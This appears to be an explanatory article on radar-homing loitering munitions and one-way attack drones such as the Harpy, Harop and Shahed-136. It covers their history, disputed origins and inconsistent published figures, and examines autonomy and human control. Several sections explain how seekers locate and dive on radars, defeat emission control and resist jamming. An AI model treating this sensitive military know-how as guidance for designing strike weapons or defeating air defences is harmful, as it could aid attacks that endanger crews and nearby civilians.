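# Radar-homing loitering munitions and one-way attack drones: how they work and the ethics of expendable autonomous strikes

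## What are radar-homing loitering munitions, and where did they come from?

A radar-homing loitering munition is a small uncrewed aircraft with a built-in warhead that circles over an area, detects an enemy radar's signals and dives into their source, destroying itself in the attack. The best-known example is the Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) first tested in 1989. Armed forces buy these weapons for suppression of enemy air defences (SEAD), which includes both destroying air-defence radars and missile launchers and frightening crews into switching off their radars, so that aircraft can pass.

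Loitering munitions are now used for much more than attacking radars. According to Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, firms in up to 24 countries make them. Many of the newer types attack tanks or people and carry a camera instead of a radar receiver. The radar-homing kind was among the first because of how air defence works.

### The radar crew's dilemma

An air-defence radar sends out radio pulses and picks up their echoes from aircraft. The delay of the echo gives the distance, and the direction of the antenna gives the bearing. A battery of surface-to-air missiles typically depends on a search radar, which sweeps a wide area for aircraft, and a fire-control radar, which tracks one aircraft to guide a missile to it. If both radars are destroyed, the crew may still have loaded launchers but has little to aim with except its own eyesight and reports from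 other units. An attacker can therefore neutralise many missiles by destroying a few radars, which is why air campaigns often begin with attacks on radars.

A radar, jammer, radio or any other device that sends out radio energy is called an emitter, and anyone with a suitable receiver can measure the direction its signal comes from. An aircraft can usually detect a radar from farther away than the radar can detect the aircraft, because the radar's pulse only has to reach the aircraft, while the echo also has to travel back and arrives far weaker.

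A crew can switch off its radar, which leaves the missile no signal to follow, but the battery can then no longer find or shoot at most of what flies past. Crews therefore limit their transmissions, a practice called emission control. This worked rather well during the Vietnam War. North Vietnamese crews defeated American radar-seeking missiles by turning their radars off and on, according to the National Museum of the USAF's *Northrop AGM-136A Tacit Rainbow*. A missile is in the air for a minute or two at most, and a crew can manage without radar for that long.

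If a drone can circle for hours, the crew can stay silent only by leaving the sky unguarded until the drone runs out of fuel, and the crew may not know when that will be. According to the museum's account of Tacit Rainbow, an American loitering missile of the 1980s, the weapon would have served its purpose whether it destroyed the radars or just kept them off the air during the main attack. A crew will stay off the air only if it suspects that a weapon is overhead. Otherwise it will transmit and be hit. Boaz Levy, an IAI executive quoted by Janes, described the company's smaller Mini Harpy as an answer to targets that "blink" for a few seconds at a time. The munition waits until the target transmits again.

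### Four weapons and what tells them apart

Journalists call nearly all of these weapons "kamikaze drones", which hides differences that are important for the law and for people on the ground.

An anti-radiation missile is a fast missile, usually fired from an aircraft, that has very little time to home on an emitter. The American AGM-88 HARM is the standard example. A radar-homing loitering munition uses the same kind of guidance but is a slow aircraft that can wait in the air. Its anti-radiation seeker is a receiver that measures the direction of an emitter and steers towards it without transmitting. One example is the Harpy, which IAI advertises as able to stay in the air for nine hours.

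A camera-guided loitering munition also waits, but an operator watches its video over a radio datalink and picks out the target. IAI's Harop, unveiled in 2009, is an example. Finally, some one-way drones fly to coordinates entered before launch and do not search for a target. Iran's Shahed-136 normally works this way.

The last three are all one-way attack drones, meaning uncrewed aircraft built to crash into their targets, but only the Harpy and the Harop are, strictly speaking, loitering munitions. In *Russia's Iranian-Made UAVs*, a 2023 commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, Uzi Rubin argues that the Shahed-136 is really a propeller-driven cruise missile, since it flies in one direction to a predetermined point. Some analysts do class it as a loitering munition, but Rubin's classification better fits how Iran and Russia had used it by then.

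These categories overlap. Britain's ALARM, an anti-radiation missile, could hang from a parachute until a radar came back on. The Mini Harpy carries both a radar seeker and a camera. Fenix Insight's *Geran-2 with passive radar homing seeker* (April 2026) described a crashed Geran-2, the Russian-built version of the Shahed-136, that reportedly had a radar-homing device with four directional antennas. If that report is right, the same airframe can be built to fly to set coordinates or to home in on radars, and nobody on the ground could tell which from its silhouette.

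These differences also determine which of the weapons count as autonomous. Here, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects a target and applies force based on sensor data without further human action. The Harpy is the usual example. Before launch, its operators set the area, the route and the radar frequencies the seeker should look for. They decide to destroy any matching radar that turns up in that area during the flight, but which radar is attacked, and when, depends on what the seeker detects. Bode and Watts caution that outsiders do not know whether any force has used the Harpy in this mode. Later versions also have a datalink that lets an operator assign targets.

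IAI, by contrast, presents the Harop as a weapon with a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each strike. The ordinary Shahed-136 falls outside the definition for a different reason. It flies for hours with nobody steering, but a person has already selected its target location.

The HARM is harder to distinguish from the Harpy because it also steers itself into a radar. But aircrew usually fire a HARM at a radar that someone has just detected, and the engagement is over in minutes. A Harpy can explode hours after a person decides to launch it, and many kilometres away.

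### From missiles to waiting drones

Radar homing dates to the Second World War, when Germany built a radar-seeking variant of its BV 246 glide bomb. The American AGM-45 Shrike of the Vietnam era could only follow the radar's signal, so crews could defeat it by switching the radar off. Later missiles such as the HARM added inertial navigation, which measures the missile's own movements, so they could keep flying in the last known direction of a radar that had gone silent. The aiming error grows the longer the radar stays off, so switching off still gave crews some protection, though less than before.

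Israel took a different approach, using drones against air defenses. *Uninhabited Middle East* (2026), a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, recounts that in the early 1970s Israel bought American target drones to distract the dense network of surface-to-air missiles that Egypt had built up facing Israeli forces in Sinai. In Lebanon in 1982, Israeli drones and decoys lured Syrian crews into switching on their radars, which anti-radiation missiles then struck. This method needed one aircraft as a decoy or lookout and a separate weapon to strike the radar. A loitering munition with a radar seeker does both jobs with a single cheap airframe.

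Several countries tried to build a radar-homing loitering munition during the 1980s. The American attempt was Tacit Rainbow, a jet-powered missile weighing 430 pounds with a 40-pound warhead. Bombers or fighters were to release it in swarms ahead of an attack, and each missile would fly to a programmed area and search for radars there. It first flew in July 1984, and the reference page *Northrop AGM/BGM-136 Tacit Rainbow* dates its public disclosure to early 1987. *Electronic Warfare* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the missile had proved unreliable in tests and that delays and rising costs had forced the Air Force to restructure the programme in 1988. The Department of Defense's own *Report on the Audit of the Acquisition of the Tacit Rainbow Anti-Radiation* system described "numerous management problems". The Secretary of Defense cancelled the programme in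 December 1990.

The German project was the Drohne Anti-Radar, or DAR. The United States and West Germany began work on such a drone together in the early 1980s, and the aircraft maker Dornier developed it on the German side. The small delta-winged drone had a rear propeller and could fly for about three hours, and one truck could carry and launch 18 of them. Crews would load a catalogue of target radars before launch. The drone was also supposed to look like a larger aircraft on radar, so that defenders would waste missiles on it. But Dornier never produced a workable seeker, and then the Soviet Union, whose radars the drone was meant to attack, dissolved. Germany ended the project in 1994.

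South Africa had its own design, the ARD-10, and its maker, Kentron, reportedly sold the plans to IAI in the late 1980s. Very few accounts of this exist. One is a blog post, Bayou Renaissance Man's *The early days of drone warfare* (2026), whose author claims to have been peripherally involved in the electronics of South African drones at the time. The post traces the ARD-10 to the fighting in Angola in 1987–88, where South African forces flew reconnaissance drones to lure Soviet-made missile batteries into firing, then shelled the positions the launches revealed. One of those drones apparently survived 16 or 17 missiles before the next missile brought it down.

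IAI was the company that succeeded in making a product, the Harpy. The version from the early 2000s took off from a ground vehicle, flew to its area and circled until its sensor detected a radar emission, then dived at the source with a 32-kilogram warhead. Buyers included China, India, South Korea and Turkey, and Bode and Watts add that Chile is a suspected customer.

### China, Taiwan and the quarrel over an upgrade

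The Chinese purchase later caused the most trouble. China bought its Harpys in 1994, according to *Flight International*. *The U.S. Factor in Israel's Military Relations with China* (Shichor, 2005) puts the total by 1999 at about a hundred drones for $55–70 million, and says Washington knew of the deal and disliked it but did not explicitly object. In 2002 the *Washington Times* reported that Harpys were at a Chinese exercise in Fujian, the province opposite Taiwan.

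Washington fought the upgrade of the drones. In 2003 Israel agreed to what it called a renewal of spare parts, and Harpy components probably arrived back in Israel in August 2004. By December American officials had concluded that Israel was improving the drones, possibly with sensors that could find a radar even after its crew had switched it off. This understandably alarmed them, since switching off is a valuable defence against the Harpy. Flight International described an improved Harpy with a datalink and a second, optical sensor, which does not need the radar to be transmitting. The Harpy contained no American subsystems, so the United States could not object that its own technology was leaking. It based its case on the danger to Taiwan and to American forces in the region, which a congressional commission had set out earlier in 2004.

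Accounts differ on how the affair ended. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Israel Seek to Cut Deal On China Arms Sales* relayed a report in the newspaper *Ha'aretz* in June 2005 that Israel would keep the components and expected to pay compensation. According to other accounts, Israel returned them to China that year without the upgrade. Because of the quarrel, Israel lost its place in the American-led Joint Strike Fighter programme for some months.

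Taiwan reportedly bought the newer Harpy, and in 2017 it exhibited its own radar-homing loitering munition, the Chien Hsiang. In 2019, Taiwan's air force announced a five-year project worth NT$80 billion, about $2.5 billion, to field a full force of them. The Chien Hsiang has the Harpy's delta wing and rear propeller, but its maker, a state defence institute, says the resemblance is coincidental.

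### From the German drone to the Shahed-136

A popular account traces the Shahed-136 back through the Harpy to the Drohne Anti-Radar, but the earlier link is less well supported than the later one. The figures below compare the four aircraft. The Iranian drones' sizes come from *Shahed-131 and 136*, an entry by CSIS, an American research institute.

| Aircraft | Length | Wingspan | Weight | Engine |
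|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drohne Anti-Radar | 2.3 m | 2.0 m | 110–142.5 kg | German two-cylinder, about 27 hp |
| Harpy | 2.7 m | 2.1 m | 135 kg | British AR731 rotary, 38 hp |
| Shahed-131 | 2.6 m | 2.2 m | 135 kg | Iranian Serat-1 rotary, 38 hp |
| Shahed-136 | 3.3–3.5 m | 2.5–3.0 m | 200 kg | Iranian copy of a German four-cylinder, 50 hp |

The last step is solid. The Shahed-136 is an enlarged Shahed-131, and both RUSI and IISS describe it so.

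The Shahed-131 is probably a copy of the Israeli Harpy. IISS states without qualification that Iran's Shahed Aviation Industries copied the Harpy in the mid-2010s, added satellite navigation and called the result the Shahed-131. CSIS repeats this, but its footnote leads back to the IISS study, so it isn't independent evidence. Rubin, writing three years earlier, called the origins of the Shaheds "quite obscure" and pointed to a possible ancestor, the Touphan, a very similar delta-winged drone pictured in the Iranian press in 2014. This doesn't necessarily contradict IISS, since the Touphan may also have been a Harpy copy. The hardware is consistent with copying. The Shahed-131 is nearly the same size as the Harpy and weighs the same, and its Serat-1 engine is a reverse-engineered version of the Harpy's AR731, though model-aircraft builders and other drone makers all over the world also use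 the AR731. IISS explains that Iran copied another Israeli drone, a Hermes 200, after it crash-landed in Iran, but doesn't explain how Iran was able to copy the Harpy.

The Shahed-136's engine has German origins, but this does not show that the drone's design does. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapon parts, found that the engine was derived from German technology that Iran had acquired illicitly almost two decades before, as CNN (2023) reported. That engine descends from a Limbach design for civilian light aircraft, whereas the DAR used a Fichtel & Sachs engine. The smaller Shahed-131, which preceded the Shahed-136, uses a copy of a British engine.

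The step from the DAR to the Harpy is the least certain. IISS says that IAI "eventually" produced the German drone as the Harpy. A more detailed version, in which Israel bought the plans after Germany gave up, conflicts with the dates, because Germany gave up in 1994, when the Harpy had been flying for five years and China was buying it. An earlier sale or some cooperation between the companies would resolve the conflict, and the IISS wording is compatible with either. The South African account has a similar problem, because a drone that grew out of fighting in 1987–88 had very little time to become an Israeli prototype by 1989. Israel has called the Harpy an indigenous design. Engineers who want a cheap aircraft that fits in a launch box on a truck may well arrive at a small delta wing with a rear propeller on their own, so the resemblance is weaker evidence of a shared origin than it seems.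 IAI probably knew of the German work and may have bought the South African plans, but it is unclear how much either contributed to the Harpy.

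## How does the munition find a radar and steer into it?

The Harpy flies towards a radar's signal, which is fairly simple in principle. It is harder to pick out the right pulses from all the other signals it receives and to steer close enough for a small warhead to damage the radar.

### Programming and launch

A Harpy mission begins in the battery's ground control centre, where operators plan it as a separate strike or coordinate it with other aircraft. According to Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System*, an account from the mid-2000s, they program and test each drone individually and enter waypoints leading to a patrol area. The drone also carries a library of hostile radar signals as its target profile, the set of sensor readings that the weapon will treat as a target. Just before launch, a radar simulator sends a test signal to check that the seeker works.

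On its current product page, IAI advertises that crews can launch the Harpy "without prior intelligence on the target's location". The drone attacks only if a matching radar transmits while it is within reach. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* compares such weapons to airborne mines, because both respond to whatever turns up with the right characteristics. Unlike a mine, which can stay dangerous for decades, a Harpy runs out of fuel within hours.

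The drone is stored in a sealed canister, where the crew can fuel or drain it. The canister doubles as the launcher, and a rocket booster pushes the drone out. One truck carries 18 canisters and a battery has three trucks, so a battery can launch 54 drones in a single attack. Defense Update describes the drones as covering an area without overlapping, which suggests that planners assign each one its own patch.

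The flight to the target area can take more than an hour. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) lists a range of 200 km for the Harpy. Ynetnews' *The missile that looks like a UAV* gives an average speed of 120 km/h for the Harpy NG (New Generation), which IAI unveiled in 2016. At that speed, a drone would take an hour and forty minutes to fly 200 km.

Nobody steers the munition in flight. *HARPY*, a page from Palladyne AI, which markets the weapon, says the munition also works without satellite navigation. It can home on a radar this way because it follows the radar's own signal, but it still needs to know its position to stay inside its patrol area. If its position estimate drifts, so does the area it searches, which is one of the few limits the operators set.

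### Picking up the signal

Once it reaches the patrol area, the drone circles or flies a search pattern while its seeker scans for radars ahead and to the sides. Physics gives it a large advantage over the radar.

A radar's beam spreads over an area that grows with the square of the distance R, so the power reaching a receiver falls as 1/R². An echo spreads twice, once on the way out and again on the way back after the aircraft scatters a little of the beam, so its power falls as 1/R⁴. If the distance doubles, the munition still receives a quarter of the power, but the radar's echo drops to a sixteenth.

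Suppose a radar sends out power P through an antenna that concentrates it by a factor G along the beam. Each square metre at distance R receives PG/(4πR²). Each square metre back at the radar receives an echo of PGσ/(4πR²)², where σ is the radar cross-section, a measure in square metres of how strongly the aircraft reflects. The first quantity is 4πR²/σ times the second.

For an aircraft with a radar cross-section of one square metre at 50 km, that ratio is about 31 billion. The radar makes up some of the difference with a much larger antenna. But even if its antenna has 5,000 times the collecting area of the seeker's, the seeker receives about six million times as much power as the radar gets back.

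These numbers overstate the practical advantage. A radar only has to detect copies of its own pulse and can add many echoes together, whereas a seeker has to sort out signals from several unfamiliar sources. A search radar also points its main beam at the drone for only a moment in each rotation. The rest of the time, the drone receives only what leaks from the antenna in other directions, through its sidelobes. If this leakage is a thousandth as strong as the main beam, the seeker in this example still receives about 6,000 times as much power as the radar does from its strongest echo.

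Turning up the radar's power does not help its crew much. Doubling the power extends the radar's range against a given aircraft by about 19%, because that range grows with the fourth root of power. It also extends the distance at which a given seeker can detect the radar by about 41%, because that distance grows with the square root of power.

The curve of the Earth often limits detection range before the signal becomes too weak. Radar waves at these frequencies travel in nearly straight lines, so a drone flying at 100 metres over flat ground can pick up a ground radar's signal from about 40 km away. At 15,000 feet, the altitude Ynetnews gives for the Harpy NG, the horizon is about 280 km away, though hills shorten both distances.

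### Measuring the direction

A single simple antenna can detect a radar but not locate it well, so the seeker needs to compare the signal at several antennas. If two antennas point in slightly different directions, the one pointing closer to the radar receives a stronger signal, and the two signals are equal when the radar lies exactly between them. The seeker reportedly recovered from a crashed Russian Geran-2 had four directional antennas, which would allow this comparison left to right and up and down.

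Another method compares when a wave reaches two side-by-side antennas. A wave from straight ahead reaches both together, while a wave from an angle θ to one side travels an extra d sin θ to the farther antenna, where d is the spacing between them. With antennas 10 cm apart and a radar one degree off the nose, the extra distance is only 1.7 mm. A receiver can detect this by comparing the wave's position in its cycle at each antenna. At 10 GHz, where the wavelength is 3 cm, 1.7 mm is about 6% of a cycle. At 1 GHz, the wavelength is 30 cm and the difference shrinks to about 0.6%, which is harder to measure.

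Small aircraft therefore have trouble homing accurately on low-frequency radars, and air-defence radars have been moving to lower frequencies. Defense Update's *IAI Introduces New Loitering Weapons for Anti-Radiation, Precision strike* (2016) attributes the Harpy NG's new seeker to this "migration". AIN's *New Loitering Munitions Feature in Growing IAI Portfolio* (2016) reports that the seeker's added coverage is mainly at lower frequencies. The published coverage is 2–18 GHz for the original Harpy and 0.8–18 GHz for the NG.

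IAI said at the time that the extension would deal with "all types of air defence radars". If the 0.8 GHz figure is right, this was an exaggeration. Some early-warning radars work in the VHF band, below 0.3 GHz, partly because stealth aircraft are easier to detect there. These radars usually cannot guide a missile by themselves, but a battery can use their data to decide where to search.

A single bearing gives a radar's direction but not its distance, and a strong signal may come from a modest radar nearby or a powerful one far away. The drone can work out the distance by moving and measuring how much the bearing changes. If it flies 5 km at right angles to its first bearing, the direction of a radar initially 10 km away shifts by about 27 degrees, while that of a radar initially 20 km away shifts by about 14. IAI's public descriptions of the Harpy do not mention whether it makes this calculation.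 It could reach a stationary transmitter without doing so by continuing to fly towards the signal.

### Comparing the signal with the target profile

On a battlefield, pulses from several radars reach the seeker mixed together. A receiver can separate them by grouping pulses that share a direction and frequency and arrive at regular intervals. It can then compare each group with the target profile.

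A radar's frequency is a first clue to its type. An antenna of a given size produces a narrower beam at higher frequencies, so radars that track one aircraft precisely tend to use higher frequencies than radars that search the sky out to hundreds of kilometres.

The timing of the pulses is more revealing. A simple pulsed radar has to wait for an echo to return before it sends the next pulse, or the echo can't easily be matched to its pulse. Radio waves take two thousandths of a second to travel 300 km and back, so a radar that searches out to 300 km in this way can send at most 500 pulses a second, while one that searches out to 50 km can send up to 3,000. Pulse length also varies between designs.

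The seeker can also use the way the signal rises and falls. A rotating search radar's beam sweeps past every few seconds. A fire-control radar tracking an aircraft keeps its beam on the aircraft, so a drone near the line of sight receives a steady stream of pulses.

Together these features can often identify a type of radar, though many modern radars change their frequency and pulse timing, and a decoy can imitate a radar's signal. A match does not establish whose radar it is, because radars of the same model may produce signals with the same frequency and timing, even when different armies operate them.

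The radar signal also does not show what is around the radar. The pulses are the same whether the radar stands in an empty field or beside a block of flats, and whether its crew is in the cabin or has run for shelter. Reflections from nearby buildings may distort the signal, but they do not show whether anyone lives there. A better receiver would not help, because people and houses do not emit radar pulses. To find out who is near the antenna, the attacker needs a camera or some other source, and that information may be hours old by the time the drone finds a match.

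According to Watts and Bode, the radar seeker on IAI's Mini Harpy can direct the munition's camera towards a signal, so that an operator can look at the target and approve the attack. IAI also offers a fully autonomous mode in which the munition attacks a transmitting radar without this check. IAI says on its product page that the Mini Harpy is the only loitering munition in the world with both a radar seeker and a camera, but Watts and Bode list both for Taiwan's Chien Hsiang.

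The ordinary Harpy's last check before attacking is the comparison with the target profile. Lawyers disagree about how far people can fulfil the duty to verify a target beforehand. Sari (2026), a professor of international law at Exeter, argues that people cannot complete this duty when they activate the weapon, because it applies to the actual object attacked.

### Choosing a radar and diving

If several radars match, the Harpy has to pick one. Defense Update writes that it "prioritizes the threat" but doesn't explain how it ranks them. A planner might rank a fire-control radar, which guides the missiles, above a search radar, or might prefer a search radar that several batteries depend on. When many drones are in the air, two may also attack the same radar and miss another. Separate patrol areas reduce that risk. In the datalink version that Flight International described, a ground station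 or an aircraft would send updates to a whole "squadron" of Harpys and set the order of attack.

The chosen drone then flies towards the signal and tips into a near-vertical dive. At the original Harpy's published top speed of 185 km/h, the last 10 km of level flight would take over three minutes. A HARM would cover that distance in about half a minute at the average speed implied by Brookings figures (55 miles in about four and a half minutes).

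The drone's aim improves as it approaches the radar, even though its seeker gets no more accurate. A direction-finding error is an angle, and the miss it causes is roughly the distance to the radar multiplied by the tangent of that angle. An error of one degree points the drone about 175 m to the side of a radar 10 km away, but only 17 m to the side at 1 km and less than 2 m at 100 m. Because the drone keeps measuring and correcting as it closes, a seeker too inaccurate for aiming artillery at a radar 10 km away may be accurate enough to guide a drone into it. A drone sent to stored coordinates gets no comparable benefit from approaching, because a 50 m error in the coordinates is the same at any distance.

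The correction works only while the radar transmits, and accuracy in the last few metres also depends on how sharply the drone can turn. IAI's current Harpy brochure gives no accuracy figure. IAI's *Mini HARPY* (2025) lists a circular error probable of under a metre for the smaller weapon, meaning half the munitions should land within that distance of the aim point. The brochure does not separate camera-guided attacks from those using the radar seeker, and a camera can usually aim more precisely.

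A steep dive reduces how far the drone misses when its aim is slightly off. If a drone 1 km from the radar is descending at 10 degrees and aims one degree too high or too low, it hits the ground about 100 m from the antenna. In a vertical dive, the same one-degree error puts it 17 m away. Many radars also have poor coverage directly overhead, so a crew may lose track of a drone during its final dive.

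IAI's current brochure, *HARPY* (2025), lists a vertical angle of strike among the weapon's advantages. Palladyne AI also mentions shallow dives, but it may have borrowed that detail from IAI's description of the camera-guided Harop, which uses very similar wording.

The warhead explodes just above the target, so it does not need to hit the antenna squarely. An antenna is large, thin and full of delicate parts, and the explosion throws fragments across its face and onto the vehicles around it. The fragments also reach people standing nearby, including people the seeker could not detect.

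### When the signal stops

If the crew switches off the radar during the dive, the Harpy loses its guidance. Defense Update says the drone can then break off the attack and go back to loitering, and according to Watts and Bode it does this automatically, without an instruction from the ground. A HARM missile cannot break off and wait in this way.

A rotating radar's main beam disappears for several seconds in every sweep, so the drone cannot pull up whenever the signal fades. Its seeker has to track the sidelobes or allow for a gap of the expected length. There must also be a height below which a diving drone can no longer pull out, so the warhead will keep falling towards a crew that switches off its radar too late. IAI's brochure does not give that height.

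After an abort, the munition starts searching again. Taiwan's Chien Hsiang works in a similar way. Watts and Bode cite officials at its maker as saying that it can keep flying for more than 500 km after losing a signal, in case the radar comes back on.

If the original Harpy finds no matching radar before the mission ends, it destroys itself over an area that the operators designated before launch. Ynetnews reports that operators can program the Harpy NG with several attack scenarios, so that if it does not find its primary target, it flies to a secondary one or crashes in a set area. The report does not specify whether the secondary target must also be a transmitting radar. If it can be a set of coordinates, an NG that finds no radar can still strike a fixed location, as an ordinary one-way attack drone does.

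### What the published figures are worth

The Harpy's reported maximum search time varies by more than a factor of three between sources, and its reported warhead size varies by a factor of two.

| | Harpy | Harpy NG |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 135 kg (Defense Update) or 114 kg (Watts and Bode) | 160 kg (Ynetnews) |
| Speed | 185 km/h maximum | 120 km/h average (Ynetnews) |
| Endurance | 2.5 hours (Brookings) or 9 hours (Watts and Bode) | About 6 hours (Defense Update) or 9 hours (Ynetnews) |
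| Frequency coverage | 2–18 GHz | 0.8–18 GHz |
| Warhead | 32 kg (Flight International) or 15 kg (Defense Update) | 15 kg (Ynetnews) |
| Drones per battery | 54 (Defense Update) | 36 (Ynetnews) |

Some of the disagreement about endurance probably comes from different versions sharing a name. Flight International reported an upgraded Harpy with a longer range and loitering time well before the NG appeared. Brookings lists an endurance of 2.5 hours and a distance of more than 300 miles, which implies an average speed of over 190 km/h, slightly above the published top speed. The figure may describe an early version flying at full speed, when a propeller aircraft burns more fuel per hour than it does while loitering.

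The nine hours that Watts and Bode list for the Harpy come from IAI's own product page from early 2023. Ynetnews gives the same nine hours for the Harpy NG and says this is 40% more than the previous model, which would give the older Harpy about six and a half hours. IAI may therefore have been describing the newer drone under the old name.

The published endurance figures for the NG itself still differ, at six hours and nine. The NG uses the Harop's airframe, and the Harop's figures differ in the same way. Flight International's *IAI's Harop ups the stakes on SEAD* gave it six hours, while IAI now gives it nine. Either IAI improved the airframe or the two numbers measure different things, such as time over the target area and total time in the air. Which explanation is right matters to a radar crew deciding how long to stay silent.

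The two warhead figures may also measure different things. Ynetnews writes that the warhead carries 15 kg of explosives, and such a warhead could weigh 32 kg with its metal casing. But Defense Update and Aviation Week's *New Loitering Munitions From IAI* both give 15 kg as the weight of the original warhead, which the NG retained. The casing supplies many of the fragments, so an estimate of the danger to bystanders based on the smaller figure could be too low.

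Sources differ even on the Harpy's dimensions. Defense Update lists it as 2.1 m long with a wingspan of 2.7 m, the reverse of the usual figures, and Watts and Bode give a wingspan of 2.41 m.

IAI's current brochure for the Harpy, dated October 2025, does not settle any of this. It advertises a longer range and extended loitering but gives no speed, endurance, frequency range or warhead weight. It also claims more than 40 years of operational experience, which would put the Harpy in service by 1985, four years before its first test.

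## How does it find command posts and other targets that give off no radar signal?

A Harpy can find an air-defence radar because the radar has to transmit a distinctive signal to work. A command post, the place from which officers direct military units, gives off no such signal. It may be a bunker, a truck or one floor of an office building. Its staff use radios, but many army radios work far below 2 GHz, the lowest frequency the original Harpy covers, and the staff can put the antennas some distance from the post.

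Someone usually has to identify a command post, either before launch, from intelligence such as intercepted messages and aerial photographs, or during the flight, through the drone's camera. The drone can fly to stored coordinates, follow commands from an operator watching its video, or use software that recognises objects in the camera image. Many newer drones combine these methods.

### Stored coordinates

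Like the ordinary Shahed-136, the first Gerans Russia fired at Ukraine in 2022 flew to stored coordinates, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*. They used satellite navigation to find their position, relied on inertial sensors when the satellite signal failed, and could not report back.

A drone needs only coordinates to hit a large headquarters that cannot move and whose location is public. Iranian Shahed-136s hit the headquarters of the US Fifth Fleet in Bahrain in February 2026, according to *U.S. Military Has Used Long-Range Kamikaze Drones In Combat* (2026), an article on the American defence news site TWZ. A headquarters in a few trucks is much harder to hit because it can leave while the drone is in flight. A Shahed takes almost five and a half hours to fly 1,000 km at its top speed of about 185 km/h. Even if the drone navigates accurately, it will hit the wrong building if the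 intelligence behind its coordinates was wrong.

Navigation can also fail. Satellite signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a fairly small jammer can drown them out. The drone then depends on its inertial sensors, whose errors add up. A steady heading error of one degree puts it 1.7 km off course after 100 km. Spoofing is more dangerous for people elsewhere because it can send the drone towards them. A spoofer broadcasts imitation satellite signals, and the drone calculates a false position from them and steers the wrong way. In May 2026 Lithuania accused Russia of steering Ukrainian drones onto the territory of NATO members (Livingstone, 2026, *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO*).

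Russia's main defense against jamming is an antenna with several elements. The receiver combines their signals so that a wave from the jammer's direction cancels itself out, while most of the satellite signals survive. Each added element lets it cancel one more direction, so a four-element antenna can resist three sources of interference and an eight-element antenna can resist seven, according to CSIS. The Geran had four elements in 2022, eight by January 2025 and sixteen by that March. The arrangement of the elements also matters. What appears to be a Russian technical report from 2024 blamed high losses on a design that put two four-element units side by side, and recommended a circular arrangement instead.

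In early 2026, a Ukrainian Air Force official claimed that, despite these antennas, electronic warfare neutralised nearly half the Gerans in some night attacks. This is Ukraine's account of its own defences.

### An operator watching video

For the Harop, IAI replaced the Harpy's radar seeker with daylight and infrared cameras and added a two-way datalink with a range of about 200 km, according to The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022), an article written with the company's help. IAI's sales brochure *HAROP* (2025) lists command posts among the Harop's targets, along with supply depots, tanks and air-defence systems.

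Before launch, the crew programs a holding area. The Harop flies there by itself while an operator periodically checks its position and condition. The operator may have several Harops in the air but searches with one at a time and monitors the rest. The operator sends that one towards the suspected target, looks at the video, marks the target and starts the attack. The Harop's tracker then follows the marked object and steers the munition into it. A second Harop can film the damage.

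From IAI's description, Bode and Watts identify four points at which people can intervene:

1. Before launch, the crew chooses the launch site and the holding area, which limit where the Harop can attack.
2. During the flight, the operator can change the route or move the Harop to another area.
3. Before the attack, the operator inspects the target on video and judges whether force is appropriate.
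4. During the dive, the operator can call off the attack if, say, a civilian walks into view, and can then use the same Harop again.

Only the first of these works without a datalink. Bode and Watts caution that, as with the Harpy, outsiders cannot verify how much a military leaves to the machine.

The curve of the Earth limits the range of a direct radio link, as it does for radar. At 200 km from a ground station on flat land, the Harop must stay above about 2,300 metres to keep direct contact. If it dives at that distance, the operator loses the picture and the chance to abort well before impact, unless a satellite or another aircraft relays the signal. Flight International described a satellite link that lets the operator select targets throughout the flight.

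A satellite link extends the range but adds delay. If the satellite is in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, the video takes roughly a quarter of a second to reach the operator and the command takes another quarter of a second to return. A car travelling at 60 km/h moves about 8 metres in that half second. The Harop's tracker solves much of this problem because the operator only has to mark the car, not steer. The delay matters more for an abort. A munition diving at 225 knots, the top speed The Aviationist gives for the current Harpy, covers nearly 60 metres in half a second, and it travels further while the operator reacts.

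An enemy can also jam the datalink. IAI says in its brochure that the Harop "overcomes challenges in communication with its immunity to GNSS jamming", which confuses two problems. Jamming GNSS (satellite-navigation systems such as GPS) affects the drone's ability to determine its position. The datalink is a separate radio connection, so immunity to GNSS jamming does not protect it.

IAI also advertises that the Harop can find its targets "without prior intelligence". This is plausible for a tank in a field or a cluster of army trucks with tall antennas, but hard to believe for a headquarters inside an office block. The operator can check that the building matches a photograph and can see the people and cars outside, but cannot see who is inside or what they are doing. The operator can therefore use the video mostly to confirm that the drone has reached the building someone else identified.

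### Software that recognises the target

Tracking software, like the Harop's, follows an object that a person has marked, while recognition software looks for objects itself by comparing the camera image with patterns it has learned from example pictures. Recognition could allow a drone to search and attack without a datalink. This would avoid jamming and delay, but it would also remove the operator's check.

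The software is less reliable when a scene differs from its training examples. Snow, smoke, a camouflage net or an unusual viewing angle can change how a vehicle looks, and the software may miss a tank or mistake a tractor for one. Bode and Watts expect the most trouble in cities, where the surroundings are complicated, constantly changing and only partly visible to sensors, so a system is more likely to encounter conditions its developers never tested.

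Recognition software is particularly unsuited to finding command posts. Tanks of one model look much alike, and a developer can collect thousands of pictures of them, but an office building that houses a headquarters looks like any other office building. The software could at best match a picture of one particular building, and the strike would again depend on intelligence that could be wrong.

Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions in 2023 and found that manufacturers mentioned artificial intelligence for only two, Russia's Lancet-3 and Turkey's Kargu-2. More recent reports describe a Russian variant called the "Geran Seeker". According to Aris (2026), in *Russia updates its drones to hit moving targets using "mesh" radios*, an operator locks it onto a target such as a locomotive from about a kilometre away, and a small Raspberry Pi computer guides it the rest of the way. Jamming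 the datalink after lock-on does not stop the attack.

If this description is right, the Geran Seeker tracks the locomotive after a person picks it. At 185 km/h, the drone covers the last kilometre in about 20 seconds. Jamming that fails to stop the drone could still prevent the operator from calling off the attack in that time.

### What a camera adds when the radar goes silent

A Harpy breaks off its attack when the radar stops transmitting, even though the antenna is still there. The Mini Harpy carries both a radar receiver and a camera, which can see the silent antenna. The two sensors complement each other. The receiver can detect a signal from far away but doesn't show the surroundings. The camera does, but a view detailed enough to identify a vehicle covers only a small patch of ground, so the operator needs to know where to point it.

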